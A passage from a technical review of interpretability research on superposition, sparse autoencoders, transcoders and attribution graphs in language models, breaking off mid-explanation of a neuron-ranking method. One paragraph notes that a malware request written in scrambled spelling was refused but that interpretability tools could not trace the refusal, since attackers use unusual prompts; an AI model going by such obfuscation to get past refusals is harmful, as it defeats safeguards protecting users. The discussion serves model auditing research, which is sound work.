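The width a network needs depends on how many features are active at once and how the network reads them. Two random directions in m dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√m. If k features are active, their interference partly cancels on a typical input and adds up to about √(k/m). On the worst input, all the terms have the same sign and add up to about k/√m. To keep the error below a fixed limit, m must therefore grow in proportion to k for typical inputs and k² for the worst ones, with an extra logarithmic factor because all n readings have to be right.

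Shi and colleagues report precise versions of these bounds for inputs with at most k active features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng showed that a single linear map can read every feature to a fixed accuracy, on every such input, if the width is of order

k² log n

and that this is nearly the least possible when k is small. A decoder that instead searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with h can recover them exactly with a width of order

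k log(n/k)

if the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. With a million features and ten active at once, the two formulas give about 1,400 and 115 dimensions, ignoring constant factors. With twenty active, they give about 5,500 and 216.

A transformer's neurons cannot run such a search, because each one only takes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function. The second formula is therefore too optimistic for them. The first formula may be too pessimistic, because the nonlinearity can remove some interference, as the ReLU does in the triangle.

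These formulas suggest the number of features could grow exponentially with width, but only if k stays fixed. If each feature is active with a fixed probability p, adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that the maximum number of features is then proportional to width. Ignoring constants, the maximum is 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension, or about 22 when p is 1% and 145 when p is 0.1%.

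### Storing features and computing with them

A circuit has to compute new features as well as store old ones, and computing features can require far more width than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose proof Shi and colleagues summarise, considered networks that receive on/off features and must output whether both features in certain pairs are on. The pairs and the order of the outputs are arbitrary, so the network's parameters have to specify them.

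Adler and Shavit's lower bound comes from counting. There are N! ways to order N outputs, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(N!) bits, which is roughly N log₂ N. A network with a fixed number of layers of width m has about m² parameters, each holding a fixed number of bits. It can therefore compute at most about m²/log m outputs, although m dimensions could *store* exponentially many features if few were active at once. For m = 1,000, the limit is about 145,000 outputs, ignoring constants. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are active.

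The bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any list of pairs. A particular list can need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues (2024) show this for the list of *every* pair of inputs, in a construction that Shi and colleagues also describe. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires only if at least two of its inputs are active. To read "A and B", they average the neurons connected to both A and B. Other active pairs set off some of these neurons too, but with few active inputs the average stays accurate. For n inputs, the number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of log n. That is already about 25 billion neurons for a million inputs, so the result is purely theoretical at realistic sizes.

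This construction shows what a circuit could look like when a layer computes in superposition. The circuit for "A and B" consists of all neurons connected to both A and B. If each neuron connects to each input with probability 10%, then a tenth of the neurons in the "A and C" circuit and a hundredth of those in the "C and D" circuit also belong to the "A and B" circuit. Removing one circuit damages all the others, and no choice of neurons avoids this.

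Hänni and colleagues also showed that a random, untrained layer allows a linear readout of every pair. Being able to read "A and B" from a layer's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model computes that combination for later use.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious method uses two neurons per input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With that method, 40 neurons would cover only 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse enough, the networks represented more features than they had neurons.

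They traced part of the mechanism in one such network. Some neurons served two inputs, a and b, with weights of different sizes, for example

neuron = ReLU(2a − ½b)

with output weights of ½ to |a| and 2 to |b|. If a is 1 and b is 0, the neuron's value is 2. It correctly adds 1 to the output for |a| but also adds 4 to the output for |b|, which should be 0. If a is 0 and b is −1, it correctly adds 1 to |b| and only ¼ to |a|. A second neuron cancels the large error by strongly inhibiting the output for |b| when a is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. This second neuron is essential to the network, but a description of the function being computed gives no reason to expect it.

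A better-known example has turned out to be doubtful. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to 100 sparse inputs. A network that computed ReLU perfectly for half the inputs and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. Their network had a lower error, apparently because it computed 100 functions with 50 neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to the architecture. The inputs pass through a fixed random embedding whose directions overlap slightly, and a residual connection carries the overlaps to the output. This is equivalent to training a simpler network on

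y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A model trained with mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it without mixing, so the mixing was not merely helping training find a good solution. The advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point. The network was apparently reducing its error by fitting part of Mx.

Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained weights. A solution they built from M alone beat the 0.083 baseline but did not match the trained network. Still, their controls show that the low error was not evidence of computation in superposition.

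A follow-up by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which Shi and colleagues discuss, removed the mixing and changed how training penalised errors. The network again handled half of the inputs and dropped the rest when the penalty used squared errors, but it handled all 100 when the penalty used errors raised to the fourth power. It did so by encoding each input in five to seven neurons and using each neuron for ten to twelve inputs. Copying one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons switched the output to the second input in every pair they tested, which is good causal evidence that the network used this code.

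A simple comparison suggests why the penalty matters. Suppose a network can either drop 50 of its 100 inputs or make a smaller error on all 100. With squared errors, the second option is better only if each error is below 71% of the error for a dropped input. With fourth powers, each error only has to be below 84%. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition in toy networks, depending on the loss. Language models minimise neither of these losses, so we can't tell from the experiment which solution they find.

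### Interference in the weights

Even a perfect list of features would not make a circuit easy to read from the weights. To connect features in different layers, researchers multiply the matrices along the path between them, which gives an effective or *virtual* weight for each pair. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that if features are in superposition, these weights are too. In the triangle, the virtual weights from the three features to the three outputs are

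| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| To 2 | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| To 3 | −½ | −½ | 1 |

The three weights of 1 perform the intended computation. The other six are *interference weights*, which exist only because the features share two dimensions. An analyst who knew all the features would still find nine connections and might describe a circuit of mutual inhibition.

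Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. In the first, it is the difference between a weight's actual value and its value in an ideal network without compression. In the second, a weight is interference if removing it would not increase the loss. The six weights of −½ are interference under both definitions, but nobody can delete them individually because all nine weights come from the same matrix W.

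In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, interference weights overlapped heavily in size with the real ones, so ignoring small weights would not reliably remove the interference. Training a second copy helped to separate the two in a simpler model, where the real weights were large in both copies and the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and colleagues describe all these findings as preliminary.

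*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured interference in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", this model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" instead raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight can therefore only make predictions worse, and other paths normally override it. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so misidentified features cannot explain it.

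Researchers replaced a model's MLP with learned features, wrote the whole model as about 331 million virtual weights, and scored each weight by how much it changed the output probabilities. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, and tens of millions of weights were helpful. They estimated that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about eight million, which is more than the model's 2.9 million parameters.

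So filtering out interference makes individual connections easier to interpret but doesn't produce a small circuit. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would help more. The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so further training might have weakened some harmful weights.

### Small average errors and rare failures

Interference is harmless on most inputs if the features are sparse, so tests on a sample of inputs can easily miss it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, study this in a model that stores n on/off features in random directions, with k of the features active. For every pair of features A and B, a threshold unit computes "A and B" by adding their readings and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5.

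When k is very much smaller than n, the required width is about 8k log n if every output must be correct on almost every draw of the directions and the input, and 16k log n if the average number of wrong outputs must approach zero.

The standards differ because many outputs share the same readings. If an active feature's reading is far too high, the network's outputs will wrongly pair it with a huge number of absent features. Such failures are very rare, but each produces an enormous number of errors. In one simulation with 1,024 active features, all outputs were correct on each of 4,096 draws, yet the average number of errors over all possible draws was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. That case involved more than 10¹⁹² features, so no real network resembles it, but it shows that a sample can completely miss the failures that dominate an average. With 95% confidence, 4,096 successes imply that fewer than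 about 1 draw in 1,400 fails, but they don't limit how many errors a failure can produce.

Failures can also be frequent when the average error is low. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so if a circuit computes one output per pair and one output in 10¹¹ is wrong, it makes about five errors per input.

An adversary who knows the directions can do more damage by choosing active features whose interference all adds up. Li and colleagues prove that the width must then grow as k² log n, instead of k log n, for the network to remain correct.

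These results apply to random directions, and trained networks may do better on familiar inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models often gave perpendicular directions to features that tended to occur together. This reduces interference on ordinary inputs but not on unusual combinations of features. A circuit found on one narrow set of prompts, such as the John-and-Mary sentences, could therefore appear free of interference but fail on other inputs. A proof that covers all inputs in a set must allow for those combinations, and its error bound can grow from layer to layer.

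### What researchers have measured in real transformers

Some overlap between directions is unavoidable when a transformer has more tokens than residual stream dimensions. The one-layer model of Turner and colleagues has 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions, so the tokens' directions cannot all be perpendicular. It is less certain how much superposition occurs among more abstract features, and some researchers think the field has overestimated it.

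Shi and colleagues describe a toy model in which strong superposition makes loss proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width. In open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. This match is indirect evidence that interference causes the loss, but does not prove it, because other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to measure superposition directly. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, and calculate each learned feature's share pᵢ of the total activity. The number of features per neuron is then

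ψ = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) ÷ (number of neurons)

The measure ψ estimates the amount of superposition in a layer. If 1,000 features are equally active in a layer of 500 neurons, ψ is 2. In toy models, ψ had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In Pythia-70M, it peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined. But ψ counts whatever features the autoencoder finds, and methods for recovering features are imperfect. It also does not measure whether those features interfere with each other.

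In a toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed. This suggests that training a network to resist such changes should reduce superposition. Results from Bereska and colleagues weaken that prediction, because in image classifiers this training sometimes increased the number of features while making the network more robust.

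Transformers can also perform well without much superposition. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to small transformers that forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic. Making the autoencoder eight times larger changed the forecasting error by an average of 0.2%, so there was little sign of hidden features. Forecasting may require fewer features than language does.

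Attention heads could share computations too. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model that solves its task perfectly by combining the outputs of two heads that attend to different tokens. Examining either head alone would give a misleading account of its role. This evidence comes from a toy model. Turner and colleagues think the four heads in their language model probably also serve several functions, but they did not measure this.

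The evidence for interference weights in large models is also indirect. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Anthropic researchers suggested that these are interference weights but, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, had no further evidence. Such a weight has no effect on the text examined, but it could have one on an input that activates both features.

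## Can learned features separate what superposition mixes?

Features in superposition cannot each have their own neuron, but they may still be recoverable because only a few are active at once. Researchers train a second network to find each feature's direction, then draw circuits between these learned features instead of between the model's heads and neurons. This does not establish that the learned features match the ones the model uses.

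### Sparse autoencoders

For an activation vector x, the *sparse autoencoder* that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling Monosemanticity* computes feature activations fᵢ and a reconstruction x̂:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

where eᵢ is the direction the encoder reads for feature i, dᵢ is the direction the decoder writes, and cᵢ and b are learned offsets. Training minimises the average of

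‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises activity, and λ sets their relative weight. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the second term, training could reduce the penalty by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ long.

The three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show why the penalty helps. Suppose only feature 2 is active, so x = (−½, √3/2). A dictionary that contains this direction needs a total activity of 1 to reconstruct x. A dictionary whose directions lie along the axes needs ½ + √3/2, or about 1.37. Training therefore favours the true direction, even though the autoencoder isn't given the features in advance.

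The penalty also causes distortions. If a feature has a true value of 1 and the autoencoder estimates it as f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature. And if two perpendicular features often occur together, each with a value of 1, the penalty is 2λ for representing them separately but only √2λ for using a single direction for the pair. The autoencoder may then learn one unit for a combination that the model represents as two features.

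Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many features had clear meanings. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. But 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest, so the largest had only about 12 million working features.

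### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from learned features in Pythia-70M. They trained autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. For each activation, they added an *error node* containing the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so features and errors together reproduce the model exactly. They then estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients and kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold.

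On subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", fewer than 100 nodes (learned features and error nodes) accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison gives the learned features an advantage, because one error node can carry a whole vector of information that the features don't capture, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse.

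Their second experiment is more persuasive because it has an external measure of success. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier's circuit contained 67 learned features. The researchers inspected each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, and set those 55 to zero. They used labelled examples of female professors and male nurses only for testing.

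| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
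| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The ideal agreement with gender is 50%, and the worst group is the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handles worst. The concept bottleneck is a rival method that classifies texts by their similarity to a list of concepts. Removing neurons worked much less well, even when the researchers used balanced data to choose them. Choosing features by human judgement alone worked as well on average as choosing them by their measured effect on gender.

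The table does not report the result of removing 55 random features out of the 67. That would also remove most gender features, though it would probably damage the recognition of professions too. The experiment also covers only one small model and an obvious cue. It is good evidence that learned features can be useful for editing a model, but they can be useful for that without being the units the model itself uses.

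### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents, but not how an MLP turns one representation into the next. A *transcoder* learns to produce an MLP's output from its input using sparsely active features. Researchers can then trace a path from one feature to another without going through the MLP's neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

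aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ Dᵏˡ aᵏ, summed over layers k up to l

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ contains the feature activations, ŷˡ is the imitation of the MLP's output yˡ, and E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss is

Σₗ ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where dᵢ joins together all the directions that feature i writes, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, this penalty comes closer to counting the active features, and it puts less pressure on strong activations.

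Transformers often amplify the same signal in layer after layer. When Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. It also shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But with the separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. If the model works this way, the simpler cross-layer graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

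When a transcoder with ten million features replaced every MLP in this model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The test used prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. A replacement that changes half of the answers is a poor basis for explaining individual ones, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt.

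### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows which learned features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the model and record the active features.
2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, so the corrected imitation gives exactly the model's output.
3. Freeze the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values on this prompt.
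4. Calculate the effect of each node on every later node.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

After step 3, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. The edge from a source s to a target t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is its total weight over all direct paths, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose three sources with activations 2, 1 and 4 have weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1. Their edges are 1.0, −0.3 and 0.4, so the target receives 1.1, which it passes on if that exceeds its threshold.

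To prune the graph, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that those entering each node sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Default pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Because the calculation uses absolute values, two strong effects that cancel each other still count as influential.

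All the influence in the graph traces back either to the words of the prompt or to error nodes, which have no inputs. On one example prompt, the share that traced back to the words was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with separate transcoders. The remaining 39% with the cross-layer transcoder came from errors that the graph does not explain.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model identifies the state first or has memorised the answer.

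The researchers sorted the features into groups by hand and labelled them. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for saying the name of a capital. Both of the activated groups then promote "Austin". The researchers concluded that the model does take the intermediate step of identifying Texas, but that it also uses a shortcut.

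To test this, they inhibited each group in the real model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting the features for saying a capital led the model to give completions that were not capitals.

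The most informative test changed the intermediate value. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain.

The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects. They also took the California features from an ordinary prompt, rather than searching for a direction that would produce "Sacramento". This makes it less likely that they found the kind of direction Makelov and colleagues warned about, one that changes the output even though the model doesn't normally use it.

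The interventions were strong, however. Inhibiting a feature meant setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, although feature activations are otherwise never negative. Direct effects on other features in the layers where the researchers intervened were also guaranteed to match the graph, because the method holds the MLP outputs in those layers fixed. The changes in the model's answers are better evidence. They support the claim that a representation of Texas helps to produce "Austin", but they don't confirm the exact strength of each connection.

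Lindsey and colleagues present this as one of their successes. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs revealed only a small part of the mechanism.

### How well do graphs predict interventions?

For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured how the later features changed. The influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so the graph is a good guide to which connections matter.

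It is a poorer guide to how the whole model will respond. The same change to the model and to its corrected imitation had effects one layer later that pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the squared error was already about 40% of the size of the effect, and discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

The addition problem 36 + 59 illustrates the difference. The graph contains one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself while keeping the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

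Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, tests whether a feature's connections help predict its effect. In one example, two features both responded to "green" and promoted green-related words. Inhibiting the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", but inhibiting the second did not. The second feature mostly fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes, and inhibiting it did change the answer when the question asked for the hex value of green.

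The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group changing the output on a given prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to have an effect. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the usual descriptions, the texts that activated each feature most, which was barely better than chance. Adding the features' connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. The researchers had chosen groups that the usual descriptions could not easily separate, so features in general should be easier to tell apart. Connections improved the prediction only modestly, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate.

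### Attention, silent features and errors

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with induction. When "Aunt" recurs in a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the essential step in an induction head. The 2021 two-matrix analysis explained more of this behaviour than the newer method does.

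Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature that marks text following "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that respond to correct answers and affect the choice, but the explanation of how attention uses them was only conjecture.

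The graph also omits inactive features. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and its features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, we may need to know why the features for declining were inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works only if someone already suspects what to compare.

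Error nodes can hide almost all of a model's computation on unusual text. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features associated with refusal, but they could not trace what had activated them. This is a problem for auditing because attackers often write unusual prompts.

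### Do the edges survive a change of threshold?

A pruned graph also depends on where the researcher sets the thresholds. In May 2025, with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open models, which makes this easier for others to check. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes the same graph under several settings and calculates for each edge

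s(e) = number of pruned graphs that contain e ÷ number of settings

The edges with s(e) = 1 form the *consensus circuit*.

One analysis compared graphs pruned at three settings, with each stricter graph contained entirely in the looser ones. Of the edges that appeared in at least one graph, only 2.5% appeared in all three, and 73% appeared in just one. Because the graphs were nested, the 2.5% were the edges of the strictest graph, and their small share is little evidence of instability.

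Parekh's main experiment avoids this problem by using nine settings, many of which pair a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for edges, or vice versa. The average overlap between two graphs was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Two reasonable choices could therefore produce circuits that share only about a third of their edges.

The edges that survive seem to matter. Parekh copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output shifted towards that answer. This produced 57% of the shift from copying every node that appeared in any of the graphs, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes and 5% for nodes matched for influence. The tests used short factual prompts and models with one to two billion parameters.

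The conference abstract for *CIRCUS* reports a consensus circuit 28 times smaller than all the pruned graphs combined, and the March 2026 version reports one about 40 times smaller. In both versions, the consensus circuit keeps most of the influence in the full graph, but influence is itself calculated from the graph. The pruned graphs also all start from the same transcoder, so an edge can appear in every one and still connect features that another transcoder would not have learned.

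### Do good scores mean that the features are real?

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations and how accurately short descriptions predict when its features are active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether dictionaries that could learn very little would do worse on such measures. They gave each feature in Gemma-2-2B's autoencoder a random direction and kept it close to that direction during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

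| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are very close, but directions kept "near random" can still learn more than that phrase suggests. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The decoder's directions here could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough for one that started perpendicular to a feature to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder's directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training the directions does help. But the usual scores are not enough to certify that a dictionary has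 found the right directions. The researchers did not test transcoders.

Changing the model instead of the dictionary leads to a similar conclusion. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with randomised weights. Descriptions of the learned features often scored about as well as those for trained models, especially in larger models. A test of abstraction did detect a difference. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider range in later layers.

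Shi and colleagues note that the network may not use a feature even if words describe it well. The Sacramento experiment intervened on features, so it is stronger evidence than any score for the dictionary as a whole.

### Is the method or the model to blame?

Frozen attention and arbitrary thresholds are clearly limitations of the method. It is harder to tell why a method fails to recover features, because nobody knows a language model's true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial data from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once. When all the features were equally common, three of four types of autoencoder recovered almost none of them, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, recovered 99.9%. This shows that the features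 were recoverable, so the other three types failed because of their method.

When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7–9%, and almost all the recovered features were common ones. Learning a rare feature does little to lower the average error that a dictionary is trained to reduce. This is a serious weakness if the behaviour of interest is rare.

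Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting point of training. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% recurred across runs. TopK autoencoders, which had recovered artificial features best, were less consistent on real activations than the older ReLU type.

Some of this instability may reflect the structure of the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that did recur carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others were mostly rare and tied to surface details of the text. Individually they changed between runs, but together they lay in regions of activation space that did recur. If a model uses a plane to represent something, two dictionaries may describe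 that plane with different but equally correct pairs of directions. A circuit drawn between such directions would look different from one dictionary to another, even if the computation were the same.

The size of the dictionary also changes what counts as one feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. Leask and colleagues (2025), whom Korznikov and colleagues cite, concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis. Narrow features are partly a product of the sparsity penalty, which can be lower when one feature represents a combination than when separate features represent its parts. But concepts also exist at several levels of detail, so there may be no single correct dictionary size. Researchers currently deal with this by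 grouping features by hand, as with "Texas", which makes the graph readable but adds another subjective choice.

Interference weights are part of the model itself, although imperfect dictionaries can add to them. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together. This weighting also hides inhibition, because if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together.

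Training several transcoders from different starting points, rebuilding the Dallas graph with each, and repeating the swap would be a direct way to separate the two sources of failure. If every graph contained a group of features for Texas and predicted the change to "Sacramento", the Texas step would not depend on a particular transcoder, even if no individual feature recurred.

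## Can circuits be read from the model's own neurons?

A circuit made of the model's own neurons needs no second network, so it has no error nodes and its units do not change when someone retrains a dictionary. Researchers mostly stopped building such circuits around 2023 because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Several studies from 2026 argue that they stopped too early.

### Why researchers left neurons

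Research on circuits began with neurons. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and traced how its neurons combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue to detect a dog head. Other neurons were harder to interpret, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, as a roadblock for the original project.

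Language models looked worse in two 2023 results that Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. In the first, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the second, from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 could explain only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons.

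*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives two further reasons why researchers moved to learned features. Models appeared to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons at once.

### Which units count as neurons?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons with learned features were wrong to treat the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as the neurons, instead of its hidden units. If only one hidden unit is active and it writes the vector (1, −1, 2, 1), counting output coordinates gives four active components instead of one. The hidden units are the more natural choice because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which encourages features to align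 with them during training.

Arora and colleagues compared circuits of hidden units, output coordinates and autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the subject-verb sentences on which Marks and colleagues had found that circuits needed far fewer learned features than neurons. For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the units using 300 pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and tested the top-ranked units on 40 more. They measured each circuit's faithfulness under mean ablation and checked whether removing the circuit destroyed the model's preference for the right verb. When they ranked units by integrated gradients, circuits of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, though still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

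A different ranking method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. In Llama and most other recent models, each neuron has a gate:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z × σ(z)

Here x is the rescaled residual stream, g and u are learned directions, and σ(z) is a number between 0 and 1. RelP freezes the attention weights, the rescaling factors and σ(g · x) at their values on the prompt. It then scores each neuron much as attribution patching does, multiplying a gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences of a pair.

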